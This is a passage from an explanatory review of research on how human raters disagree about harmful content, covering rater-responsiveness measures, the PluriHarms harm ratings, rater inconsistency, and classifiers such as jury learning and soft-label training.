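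WRA gives no credit for ties, whereas a more familiar measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), gives half credit and would be 7/9 = 0.78 here. A rater who picks randomly among five scores, each equally often, will tie on a fifth of pairs and be right on half of the rest, so their WRA is 0.4 and their AUROC is 0.5. The WRA for random answers also depends on which scores a rater favours. A random rater who gives 60% of items a 0 and uses each other score for 10% has a WRA of only 0.3. Two groups can therefore have different WRAs just because one of them uses 0 more often.

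Mishra and colleagues combine the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low.

### Three simulated scoring patterns

To justify new measures, Mishra and colleagues had to show that existing ones miss something. They simulated 30 crowd raters who scored 1,000 items from 0 to 4, and 30 policy raters with different thresholds. The crowd raters followed one of three patterns:

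- **Normal:** they scored according to severity.
- **Downward shift:** they lowered a proportion of their scores of 2 or more.
- **Conservative:** they gave 0 to everything except highly severe items, and gave those a random score above 0.

The downward shift hardly changed MPA but clearly lowered WRA, because more safe and unsafe items ended up with the same score. Under the conservative pattern, WRA stayed about the same, since severe items still scored above 0, but MPA fell sharply because a 4 no longer meant anything worse than a 1. AUROC and Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, behaved like WRA and barely changed under the conservative pattern. The same trends appeared on longer scales, with top scores from 6 to 24.

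The simulation shows that MPA can detect a problem that the usual measures miss, but not whether the problem is common among real people. It also leaves out the hardest case, in which raters sincerely disagree about which of two items is worse. The simulated raters' perceptions differed only in overall strictness, so they all ranked the items in the same order.

### DIVE scores against policy raters

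A group's score for a DIVE pair is the most common score among its members. With 30 groups, each has so few raters per pair that this is often one person's answer. For example, one East Asian Gen Z woman gave the picture of a stubbed toe a 4 and another gave it a 2. The 2025 version resolved such ties in favour of the more harmful score, while the revision picks one of the tied scores at random.

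The Latine and East Asian groups had the lowest MPA when the policy raters' votes were the reference, but their WRA was similar to that of other groups. Among East Asian raters as a whole, the share of "unsafe" votes did not rise consistently between scores 1 and 3. Mishra and colleagues conclude that these groups can tell very harmful images from harmless ones but don't reflect finer differences in severity as other groups do.

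Another possibility is that the groups contain both strict and lenient people. Suppose lenient members give a 1 only to fairly bad images, while strict members readily give mild images a 2. The share of "unsafe" votes can then drop from score 1 to score 2 even if every member ranks the images perfectly. This seems especially plausible for the East Asian category, because it also included Middle Eastern raters.

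The results also vary by type of harm. The table gives MPA first and WRA second.

| Group | Sexually explicit | Violent | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.45 / 0.64 | 0.31 / 0.54 | 0.21 / 0.51 |
| Black | 0.44 / 0.65 | 0.26 / 0.51 | 0.21 / 0.48 |
| South Asian | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.25 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.52 |
| East Asian | 0.41 / 0.66 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.51 |
| Latine | 0.34 / 0.62 | 0.29 / 0.55 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

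Latine raters have the lowest MPA only for sexually explicit images. For violent images, they have the second-highest MPA, after white raters. Saying that Latine raters are generally less responsive to severity would therefore be misleading.

Many of the other gaps are too small to interpret. Mishra and colleagues report confidence intervals within ±0.01, which seems too narrow. If a group gives a score of 4 to 50 pairs, those pairs have 250 policy votes. Even if the votes were independent, the share of "unsafe" ones would be uncertain by up to about ±0.06, and the real uncertainty is larger because votes on the same pair are not independent. Mishra and colleagues say that Latine and Black raters are the most responsive to bias, and suggest that the guidelines may reflect these groups' experiences. But the harmonic means are 0.30 for both groups and 0.29 for white raters, and Black raters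 have the lowest WRA of the five groups.

All the groups have their lowest MPA on bias. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to bias being harder to judge objectively. Part of the reason may be that policy raters rarely vote "unsafe" on stereotypes, and MPA falls when unsafe items are rare. Suppose a rater gives scores of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of unsafe items, and to 50%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of safe items. MPA is 0.60 if half of the items are unsafe but 0.32 if one in ten is, even though the rater behaves the same way. WRA is 0.73 in both cases. In the table, WRA for bias is close to WRA for violence, so the lower MPA for bias may be due more to the reference than to the crowd.

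Among age groups, Gen X had the highest MPA for bias, at 0.29, compared with 0.21 for Gen Z and 0.20 for millennials. Mishra and colleagues describe Gen X as the most responsive to fine differences in the severity that the guidelines capture. But in Rastogi and colleagues' simulated safety evaluations, Gen Z flagged more bias than older raters. If the guidelines or the policy raters overlook some kinds of bias, a group that notices those kinds will appear less responsive.

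### DIVE scores against the rest of the crowd

With the other crowd raters as the reference, the Black groups had the lowest MPA and WRA. The images and the Black raters' scores hadn't changed, so responsiveness describes how closely a group's scores follow the reference raters' votes, rather than a fixed ability of the group.

Other analyses of DIVE point to a difference of opinion. Rastogi and colleagues compared each of the 30 groups' ratings with those of every other group and found generally lower correlations for Black raters. As the previous section described, Black raters under 44 also agreed with each other more than with everyone else. Careless answers would not produce that agreement, so for younger Black raters the low figures probably reflect a partly shared view that the rest of the crowd doesn't hold.

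It is harder to argue that Black Gen X men, who had the lowest average correlation of all 30 groups, share a view, because Black Gen X raters agreed with each other no more than raters in general did. The East Asian and Latine groups, which had low MPA against policy raters, also had little internal agreement. Among Gen X raters, internal agreement was only 0.19 for East Asian people and 0.20 for Latine people.

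Strict groups are also at a small technical disadvantage. The crowd reference excludes the group being evaluated, so it differs slightly for each group. Black raters gave the highest average scores, so the crowd without them casts fewer "unsafe" votes, and fewer "unsafe" votes tend to mean a lower MPA.

### Religion and LGBTQ+ identity in toxicity ratings

Mishra and colleagues also applied the measures to a much larger set of ratings of human-written comments. The ratings come from *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021), in which 17,280 people in the United States rated 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The researchers deliberately included more comments of the kind that raters in a pilot study had disagreed about. Five people rated each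 comment, and all five gave the same score to only 15% of the comments.

Raters who said religion mattered to them had a lower MPA than those who said it didn't, and LGBTQ+ raters had a lower MPA than other raters. The study had no policy raters, so the only available reference is other crowd raters.

Both groups were also stricter. Kumar and colleagues modelled the odds that a rater would rate a comment at least "moderately toxic", holding the rater's other characteristics constant.

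| Raters | Compared with | Odds of rating a comment toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Religion very important | Religion not important | 1.84 times as high |
| Religion somewhat important | Religion not important | 1.57 times as high |
| LGBTQ+ | Not LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times as high |
| Have been a target of toxic content | Have not | 1.48 times as high |
| Aged 18–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.24 times as high |
| Have witnessed toxic content | Have not | 0.78 times as high |

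Strictness alone can lower MPA, although a general shift in scores made little difference in the simulation. Suppose the worst 20 of 100 comments are toxic according to the reference, and two raters rank all 100 correctly. The first gives a 4 to the worst ten, a 3 to the next ten, and scores of 0 to 2 to the rest, and has an MPA of 1. The second gives a 4 to the worst 40 and scores of 0 to 3 to the rest. Only half of the second rater's 4s go to toxic comments, and this rater's MPA is 0.33. A low MPA for a strict group is therefore weak evidence that the group orders comments badly.

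The groups may also see severity differently. Religious raters were especially likely to label toxic comments as profanity or threats, so they may give swearing more weight than others do. Kumar and colleagues suggest that LGBTQ+ raters recognise hostile language that others miss. If so, the majority's votes are a poor guide to the severity of those comments, and a lower MPA would partly reflect hostility that the majority missed.

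### What a low score can mean

Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that low results can have several causes and recommend steps for each pattern.

| Pattern | Possible reasons | Recommended steps |
|---|---|---|
| MPA and WRA both low | The raters see severity differently from the reference, they misunderstood the scale, or the reference is noisy | Check the scores and the reference on a small set of trusted items, and consider clearer instructions |
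| Low MPA | The raters leave some scores unused, or higher scores don't go with more "unsafe" votes | Look at how often the raters use each score, plot the share of "unsafe" votes, and encourage them to use the full scale |
| Low WRA | Many safe and unsafe items have the same score | Compare those items in pairs, and check whether the raters favour the midpoint |

Unused scores can greatly lower MPA. A rater who gives a 4 to every item the reference calls unsafe and a 0 to every other item agrees with the reference completely and has a WRA of 1. But the code that Mishra and colleagues provide skips unused scores, leaving only the comparison between 4 and 0, so the gain is 1 out of a possible 6 and MPA is 0.17. The rater in the earlier example whose 3s were milder than their 1s had an MPA of 0.42. A developer who looked only at MPA would prefer that rater to the one who makes no mistakes but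 uses only the ends of the scale.

A developer who wants graded information may still be right to value the middle scores, since a rater who uses only 0 and 4 is effectively giving a binary rating. But encouraging raters to use the full scale could make the data worse. Someone who sincerely judges every image in a set to be either harmless or terrible would have to invent distinctions, and their MPA could rise without their opinions becoming any clearer.

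Raters may also be scoring something other than what the reference measures. When Wang and colleagues analysed the comments in DIVE, they found that a mismatch between the prompt and the picture often contributed to perceived harm. A rater who consistently gives inaccurate pictures higher scores has a coherent idea of harm, but those scores will look erratic when compared with the policy raters' votes.

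*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* distinguishes three sources of disagreement, each with its own remedy. Mistakes call for quality control, ambiguous policies call for clearer wording, and differences in values call for deliberation about whose views to include. Any of the three can lower MPA or WRA, so a developer choosing a remedy needs other evidence, such as agreement within the group, raters' comments, and results against more than one reference.

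### Selecting the most responsive raters

Mishra and colleagues suggest that their measures can inform rater selection, for example by choosing the most responsive raters within each group. This is attractive when a project can collect only three to five ratings per item, because every group stays in the pool and the scores should contain less noise. Someone who answers at random over many items will have an MPA of about 0, so this selection would remove careless raters.

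For individuals, though, the measures are noisy. Each person in DIVE rated only about 50 pairs. If someone gave three of them a 4, those three pairs determine the share that counts most in that person's MPA. In the toxicity study, each person rated 20 comments, the same 20 as four other people. A rater's reference would be the votes of at most those four, and if their votes were unusual, a careful rater could look unresponsive.

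Selection can also favour raters who conform. Suppose 12 of a group's 20 members consider stereotypes very harmful, but the policy raters usually pass them. If a developer keeps the ten members who best match the policy raters, the eight more lenient members could all stay, with only two of the other 12. Support for the group's majority view would fall from 60% to 20%. The final pool would still have the intended number of people from each group, but this group would now appear to agree with the policy.

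Mishra and colleagues reply that the measures are not for excluding groups. Choosing the best raters within each group excludes no group, but it doesn't prevent the problem in the example. The 2025 version also went beyond selection within groups. It listed a process for sampling "raters and rater groups" with high responsiveness among the benefits of the measures, and it proposed prioritizing items that highly responsive groups consider very unsafe. Under a crowd reference, both ideas would give Black raters in DIVE less influence.

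Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) describe the same risk in older statistical models that estimate each rater's competence. Those models treat the consensus as correct, so they can score a minority group's shared view as incompetence. Their model, NUTMEG, instead estimates a separate correct label for each group and judges raters against their own group. In simulated data with 150 raters, a fifth of them from a minority group, NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct label for everyone.

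NUTMEG assumes that everyone in a group gives the same label unless they are answering carelessly. This is false for DIVE, where even the most cohesive group disagreed a great deal. NUTMEG also treats labels as separate categories, not as points on a scale. But a developer could apply the same idea to MPA and WRA by comparing each rater with the rest of their group. Each ethnic group in DIVE gave about six ratings per pair, leaving about five votes for comparison, as many as the policy raters provide. A rater with a sincere view that few others in their group share would still score low.

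## PluriHarms: separating differences of opinion from inconsistent answers

A score that only one rater gives may be a sincere opinion or a mistake, but *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) finds that most research treats all variation between raters as one or the other. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) collected 15,000 harm ratings for *PluriHarms* and treat disagreement among raters as information about people's values. A re-analysis of the same ratings, published a few months later, argues that many such ratings may express no real preference.

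### 150 prompts from harmless to harmful

Li and colleagues wanted prompts that people would disagree about. They started with 5,692 prompts from AIR-Bench 2024, a safety test based on regulations and company policies. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each, from level 0.0 (completely benign) to level 1.0 (unambiguously harmful). For a prompt about illegal firearms, the mildest version asked about the legal steps for buying a gun, the middle one asked whether private sales are untraceable, and the most harmful one asked for a guide to smuggling.

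Two other models then labelled each of the 62,612 prompts with the harmful actions and effects it might lead to and the human values it involved. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate sets and keeps the best ones, selected the final 150. Its targets were to take 64% of them from levels 0.4 to 0.6 and to cover the types of harm evenly. As with DIVE, the amount of disagreement is therefore little guide to how much raters would disagree about ordinary use.

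One hundred people in the United States each scored all 150 prompts. For each prompt, they imagined that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate response, then scored the potential harm from 0 to 100. A prompt can therefore score 90 even if every real chatbot would refuse it. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of a 0 and a question about how to traffic children as an example of a 100.

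The raters agreed with the researchers about clear cases. As a check, the researchers had added three plainly harmful prompts and three plainly harmless ones, and the raters scored the harmful ones 92 on average and the harmless ones 7. For the main set, the rank correlation between the intended level and the human ratings was only 0.59, partly because so many prompts came from neighbouring levels in the middle.

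### What a scale from 0 to 100 gains and loses

On a five-point scale, a rater who finds one prompt slightly worse than another has to give both the same score or exaggerate the difference. If we cut the 0–100 scale into five equal bands, scores of 41 and 59 would fall into the same band, while 39 and 41 would fall into different ones. A finer scale avoids this and can show that one rater is a few points stricter than another.

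The extra precision is partly illusory, because few people could say why a prompt deserves 62 and not 63. With 101 options for 150 prompts, each rater uses most scores at most twice. Measures that need many items at each score, such as monotonic precision area, would work only after grouping the scores. The regressions that Li and colleagues use also treat a step from 10 to 20 as equal to a step from 80 to 90, although the instructions define only the two ends of the scale.

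### Prompt features and rater traits

Li and colleagues recorded ten demographic traits, including political affiliation and how much online toxicity a rater had experienced. They also measured moral views, values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI, and reduced these to three factors. The table shows how much of the variance in the ratings each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
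|---|---|
| 42 labelled features of the prompts | 27.3% |
| 70 measures taken from a language model's internal activations | 39.1% |
| Rater traits | 2.3% |
| Rater traits and their interactions | 6.9% |
| Prompt features and rater traits together | 30.7% |

Harm to children, self-harm and crime raised the ratings most. Psychological and social harm had negative coefficients, so prompts with these labels scored lower than otherwise similar prompts. Li and colleagues conclude that people give more weight to immediate, tangible dangers than to abstract ones.

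People who had experienced more online toxicity or used social media more gave higher scores. Men, liberals and people with more education gave lower ones. Ethnicity had no significant effect by itself, but the researchers grouped all non-white raters together, so differences between Black and Asian raters, for example, could have cancelled out.

The effects of some rater traits depended on other traits or on the prompt. Political differences were larger among people with more experience of toxicity, and white raters gave slightly more weight to harm to children. But the combinations of traits and prompt features had very small effects. The largest coefficient was 0.036 standard deviations, or about one point on the 100-point scale.

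Even these modest figures may be too high, because the study has only 150 prompts and 100 raters, however many ratings they produce. Ten traits assigned to the raters at random would explain about 10% of the differences between raters' average scores. By a rough estimate from the published figures, those differences make up 15% of the total variance, so the random traits would explain 1.5% of the total, compared with 2.3% for the real ones. For the model with interactions, 24 random predictors would explain 3.6%, compared with 6.9% for the real ones. The researchers also selected those 24 from a larger pool, which increases the amount they could explain by chance. The prompt features have the same problem, since 42 random ones would explain about 28% of the differences between prompts' average scores.

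The low figures for traits mean that someone's age, politics and values predicted their scores poorly, not that people mostly agreed. The models' unexplained variance includes both slips and opinions that no recorded trait predicts. Each person rated each prompt only once, so the data can't show how much comes from slips and how much from opinions.

### Predicting one person's ratings

If traits predict a person's ratings poorly, their earlier ratings might do better. Li and colleagues tested this by giving models a person's ratings of 100 prompts as examples and having them predict that person's ratings of the other 50. They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual ratings, after rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1. An error of 0.2 means that predictions were off by an average of 20 points on the original 100-point scale.

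| Model and method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| WildGuard, yes/no label | 0.403 |
| Random guesses | 0.386 |
| WildGuard, probability that the prompt is harmful | 0.364 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to average ratings | 0.361 |
| SafetyAnalyst, fitted to one rater | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1, no example ratings | 0.263 |
| GPT-4.1, shown average ratings | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, given a written profile of one rater's values | 0.233 |
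| GPT-4.1, shown one rater's own ratings | 0.196 |

The two specialised safety models did badly. WildGuard's yes/no labels had a larger error than random guesses, because a label of 0 or 1 is far from any rating in the middle of the scale. Its probabilities were hardly better than answering 0.5 every time. That constant answer would give an error of at most 0.37 if the random guesses were spread evenly over the scale. But WildGuard was trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, and its probability measures confidence in that decision, not severity.

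Personalisation reduced GPT-4.1's error from 0.254 to 0.196, about six points on the original scale. Some of this gain may come from learning how strict each person is. To check this, the model could be compared with a prediction that takes each prompt's average rating and raises or lowers it by the rater's usual distance from the average. Li and colleagues don't include this comparison, so their results can't show how much the model learned about a person's views on particular harms. The method also needed 100 ratings from each person, which few chatbot users would provide.

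### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Personalisation assumes that each person has a stable opinion to predict. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this assumption for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains chatbots on human judgements through reward models. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers.

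Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no opinion but has to answer.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out.
- **Measurement artefacts:** the rater misread the item or misunderstood the task.
- **Genuine preferences:** the rating reflects the rater's actual values or tastes.

A clear example of a non-attitude comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbots' replies. One person saw the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

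PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so the researchers looked for pairs with similar meanings. They found seven and judged three equivalent. When the same person rated both prompts in an equivalent pair, the scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One pair was about how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored the two prompts 100 and 0.

A gap of 100 points is hard to defend, but the reactor prompts may not be equivalent. One asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximise power output. Raters gave the first an average of 80 and the second 65. The wording may have swayed them, as Ghafouri and colleagues believe, or they may have thought the first request showed worse intentions. A single researcher decided what counted as equivalent, and the paper acknowledges that others might disagree.

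### The inconsistency ratio

With so few pairs, the researchers needed another way to compare all the raters. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme ÷ average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

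Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. Suppose someone rates five privacy prompts 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, which gives a variance of 62.5. If random sets of five ratings from the same person have an average variance of 625, the ratio is 0.1. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent ones. Most raters had an average ratio below 1, and there was no separate cluster of bad raters.

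Ghafouri and colleagues then split the raters at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and mean rating was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistency makes ratings more lenient, so collecting more ratings won't cancel out its effect.

The abstract reports that filtering out inconsistent raters shifts mean ratings by over 13 points and flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Both figures seem to overstate the effect. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves of the raters, so dropping one half would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

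The 18.6% comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it on 11. The published percentage matches the sum, 28 out of 150, but filtering out the inconsistent raters changed only 17, or 11.3%. Some changes are also unsurprising when many prompts are borderline and the remaining raters are stricter.

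None of the 14 traits that the researchers tested, including age, ethnicity, education and politics, predicted who was inconsistent at the 5% significance level. A developer therefore couldn't screen out inconsistent raters by their background. But with 97 raters in this analysis, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out moderate differences. For example, the 95% interval for Black raters runs from about −0.05 to 0.11, while the ratios of individual raters typically differ by about 0.09.

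### How a careful rater can look inconsistent

Variation within a theme counts against a rater in this ratio, even though the prompts within a theme can differ in severity. Suppose five prompts about crime range from a harmless legal question to a request for help with a robbery. A careful rater might give them 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100. A rater who gives 80 to anything that mentions crime has a variance of 0 and looks perfectly consistent. If the careful rater's scores vary just as much across other prompts, that rater's ratio will be about 1, the same as for someone who answers at random.

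The ratio can also mistake leniency for inconsistency. Take 20 prompts, of which the ten most harmful share a theme, and two raters who rank all 20 correctly but use only scores of 0 and 100:

- The strict rater gives 100 to the worst 12. Every prompt in the theme gets the same score, so the ratio is 0.
- The lenient rater gives 100 to the worst four. The scores are more mixed within the theme (four out of ten) than overall (four out of 20), so the ratio is about 1.6.

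Neither rater has made a mistake, but a filter based on the ratio would keep the strict one and remove the lenient one. If a theme contained only mild prompts, the filter would do the opposite. In PluriHarms, the themes mark subjects relevant to safety, and prompts that fitted none of them didn't count towards any theme, so harmful prompts probably outnumber mild ones. Some of the 13-point gap could therefore come from the formula. The researchers could check by simulating raters who differ in strictness but never contradict themselves, and measuring the resulting gap.

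Another result suggests that the ratio depends heavily on the prompts. The ratio varied about twice as much between themes (standard deviation 0.19) as between raters (0.09), as we would expect if some themes contained a wider range of severity.

Like selecting raters by responsiveness, filtering by this ratio could remove sincere opinions, in this case from people who think most borderline prompts are acceptable. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting raters this way would improve a reward model.

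### What repeated ratings would add

The most direct way to separate opinion from noise is to have the same person rate the same item again. We can think of a score as the sum of four parts:

score = prompt's average + rater's strictness + rater's opinion of this prompt + momentary variation

With one rating per person and prompt, the last two parts can't be separated. Suppose their combined variance is 600. If people rate some prompts twice and the squared difference between their two scores averages 400, half of that, or 200, is the variance from momentary variation. The remaining 400 comes from stable differences of opinion, so two-thirds of what looked like noise is real disagreement. This assumes that a slip on one occasion doesn't make the same slip more likely on the next.

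Repeating questions can also show what kind of inconsistency a study's answers have. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over up to ten sessions in two weeks. In the larger of two experiments, the 52 people who answered enough questions made their usual choice more than 99% of the time in easy cases and 86–88% of the time in controversial ones.

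Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern well. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice in a controversial case, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. They also changed their answers more often when their other choices implied that they valued the two patients almost equally. Harm ratings could work the same way. Someone who gives a prompt 45 one day and 55 the next has crossed a cut-off of 50, but has rated the prompt as borderline both times.

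Large disagreements between raters may be less stable than small ones. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two raters scored how subjective 250 texts were on a fine-grained scale, then scored them again. Their scores changed most where they had originally disagreed most, and their second scores agreed much better, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this improvement is expected, because an unusually large gap often includes a slip that won't recur. A developer who looks for differences in values among the most disputed items from a single round will therefore also collect many slips.

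People can give fairly stable ratings on a shorter scale even when they disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses from 1 to 5, then rated some pairs again after a delay. The same person's score changed by only 0.2 to 0.3 points on average, while the correlation between different people's scores for similarity of meaning was 0.45. Harm ratings might be less stable, because judgments of harm are more personal than judgments of similarity.

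Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. They also say that judging an individual's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, which would be 10–13% of the items in a study with 150 prompts. Estimating the overall split between opinion and noise would need fewer repeats per person, because a developer can pool them across all the raters.

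Asking raters to explain their unusual scores is a less reliable alternative. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* notes that people often can't accurately report how they reached a decision, and may make up a reason afterwards.

Repeated ratings can't detect a rater who misunderstands the task the same way each time. The DICES raters who judged the user's words instead of the chatbot's reply might have done the same a week later. Likewise, a PluriHarms rater who scored how alarming a prompt sounded, without considering what harm a helpful answer could do, might give very stable scores. A developer could look for such raters by including prompts that sound alarming but have harmless answers, and checking who gives those prompts high scores both times.

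## Classifiers that keep the disagreement: juries, individual raters and soft labels

In PluriHarms, GPT-4.1 predicted people's harm ratings best when given each person's earlier ratings. A developer can train a classifier on the same kind of information by using every rating instead of one label per item. Jury learning and multi-annotator models predict each rater's response separately, while soft-label training predicts the share of raters who choose each option. A filter still needs an aggregation rule to decide what to block, but the developer can choose the rule after training and change it later.

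### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide whose opinions count and how much. They used Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings, numbered from 0 to 4. The method works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict the score each rater would give a new comment. The model combines the comment's text with what it has learned about the rater and the rater's groups.
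2. Choose the make-up of a jury, for example 12 seats with six women and six men.
3. Fill the seats with randomly chosen raters who fit the description, predict their scores and take the mean.
4. Repeat this with 100 juries and report the median of their means.

The jurors are real people who rated other comments, but they never see the new comment or discuss it. The system also reports how many of the sampled juries reached each verdict, so a developer can see whether the result depends on which jurors were drawn.

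With scores, the jury's result is close to an average of the group means weighted by number of seats, so the choice of jury matters only when the groups disagree. A jury with six seats for each group would give items A and B from the first section the same score, 1.8. If the second group gets nine of the 12 seats, item A's score rises to (3 × 0.2 + 9 × 3.4) ÷ 12 = 2.6, while item B's stays at 1.8 because its two group means are equal.

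Developers can also make the jury depend on the comment, for instance by adding women when a comment is about women. They can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose women would give a comment 1.3 on average, men would give it 0.8, and the cut-off is 1. A jury of six women and six men would average 1.05, so the comment counts as toxic. Replacing one woman with a man leaves the average just above 1, but replacing two lowers it to 0.97 and reverses the verdict.

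Munir and colleagues argue that majority voting usually favours a Western, white and male perspective. To find out what people would choose instead, Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the designs. Compared with the original dataset, which was 74% white, the moderators' juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people.

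On average, 13.6% of the decisions differed from those of a standard classifier trained on combined labels. Two randomly chosen raters disagreed 46.4% of the time about the comments whose decision changed, compared with 37.2% for the rest.

The choice of jurors can't explain all of the 13.6%, because the jury system also uses a better model. When Gordon and colleagues predicted the mean score of ten actual raters, without changing the raters, the average error was 0.27 for the jury model and 0.41 for the standard one. Some decisions would therefore have changed even with a jury that matched the original raters. The paper doesn't test such a jury, so we don't know how many.

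The jury model's advantage is larger for individual raters. The standard classifier's predictions of a person's score were off by 0.90 points on average, compared with 0.81 for a version of the jury model that knew only each rater's groups and 0.61 for the full model. The standard classifier was much less accurate for Black raters (average error 1.12) than for Asian raters (0.83), while the full model had similar errors for both (0.65 and 0.62). Part of the gain may come from learning how strict each rater is, because Kumar and colleagues had already found that adding a fixed correction for each person made predictions much more accurate.

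The method does not ensure that a jury is fair. A developer could choose a jury that excludes the people a comment attacks, or could blame the jury for an unpopular decision. Gordon and colleagues propose that organisations publish the make-up of their juries so that users can object.

### One output for each rater

Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, use a simpler design. A shared language model, BERT, turns a text into a list of numbers, and a separate output layer for each rater uses those numbers to predict that rater's label. Each rating in the training data adjusts both the shared model and that rater's layer, so every layer benefits from posts its rater never saw. The researchers take a majority vote of all the predictions to get a single verdict.

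They tested the design on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. Eighteen raters had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with about three raters per post. The table shows how well each model predicted the raters' majority label. Precision is the share of flagged posts whose majority label was hate speech, recall is the share of hate speech posts that the model flagged, and F1 combines the two.

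| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One output, trained on majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
| A separate model for each rater | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model, one output per rater | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

The shared model had the best F1, but it missed more hate speech than the standard model. A developer who mainly wants to avoid misses might prefer the standard model, or block a post even when fewer than half of the outputs label it as hate speech.

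Disagreement among the outputs also gives a measure of uncertainty. When the outputs split, the real raters had often split too, and these splits predicted rater disagreement better than two common measures of a standard model's confidence. A filter could send such posts to a person. But separate outputs aren't necessary for this, since a model that Davani and colleagues trained to predict only the amount of disagreement did about as well.

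The design needs many ratings from each person. The 18 Gab raters labelled about 4,800 posts each. In a second dataset, on emotions, some of the 82 raters had labelled fewer than 100 posts, and the shared model beat the standard one on only two of six emotions. With only the 53 raters who had labelled more than 1,000 posts, it did better on four, but the margins were too small to mean much.

Training a separate output for each of Kumar and colleagues' 17,280 raters would also take a lot of computation. Davani and colleagues suggest grouping raters who tend to agree and giving each group one output, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) uses such groups. Jury learning handles many raters by storing a short list of numbers for each one.

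### Soft labels

Soft-label training doesn't need to know who gave which rating. Its usual loss is cross-entropy:

loss = −sum over options c of p(c) × log q(c)

Here p(c) is the share of raters who chose option c, and q(c) is the probability the model gives it. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the raters' shares. With a majority label, p(c) is 1 for the winning option and 0 for the others, so the loss is lowest when the model gives the winning option a probability of 1.

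For item A, the shares for scores 0 to 4 were 40%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 30%. The table compares two predictions, using natural logarithms.

| Prediction for item A | Loss with the most common score (0) as the label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 90% for 0, 2.5% for each other score | 0.11 | 2.26 |
| The raters' actual shares | 0.92 | 1.42 |

Training on the most common score rewards the model for ignoring the 30% of raters who gave the item a 4.

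A developer can get the same loss without calculating any shares, by using each rating as a separate training example and giving every item equal total weight. The average of −log q over an item's ratings equals the soft-label loss. Giving each training example a single label therefore doesn't lose the disagreement, but keeping only the majority's label for each item does.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distributions In, Distributions Out* that when people have good reasons to disagree, the distribution of their answers is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one true label. They trained small classifiers with soft and majority labels on three datasets, covering logical relations between sentences, politeness, and hard-to-recognise images. Soft labels improved accuracy on logical relations from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no clear difference on the other two datasets.

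The soft-label models also matched the raters' distributions more closely, as measured by KL divergence (the cross-entropy minus its lowest possible value). The abstract reports an average improvement of 32%, but in the paper's results that figure applies only to the images. The improvement was 13% for sentence relations and 16% for politeness, so the average is about 20%.

Singh and colleagues also recommend collecting several ratings per item for safety and toxicity, although they tested neither. The number of ratings matters because a distribution from a few people is a noisy estimate. If 70% of a population would call an item harmful, three randomly chosen raters will all give the same answer 37% of the time, and the soft label will then show no disagreement. A model can average out some of this noise across similar items, but the shares from three raters on a single item are still only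 a rough estimate.

Even a perfect soft-label model can't be used to identify who disagrees. It would predict that 30% of people give item A a 4, but not that all of them belong to the second group. A developer who might later want to give that group more weight needs a model of individual raters, or at least of groups.

### Why the order of the scores matters

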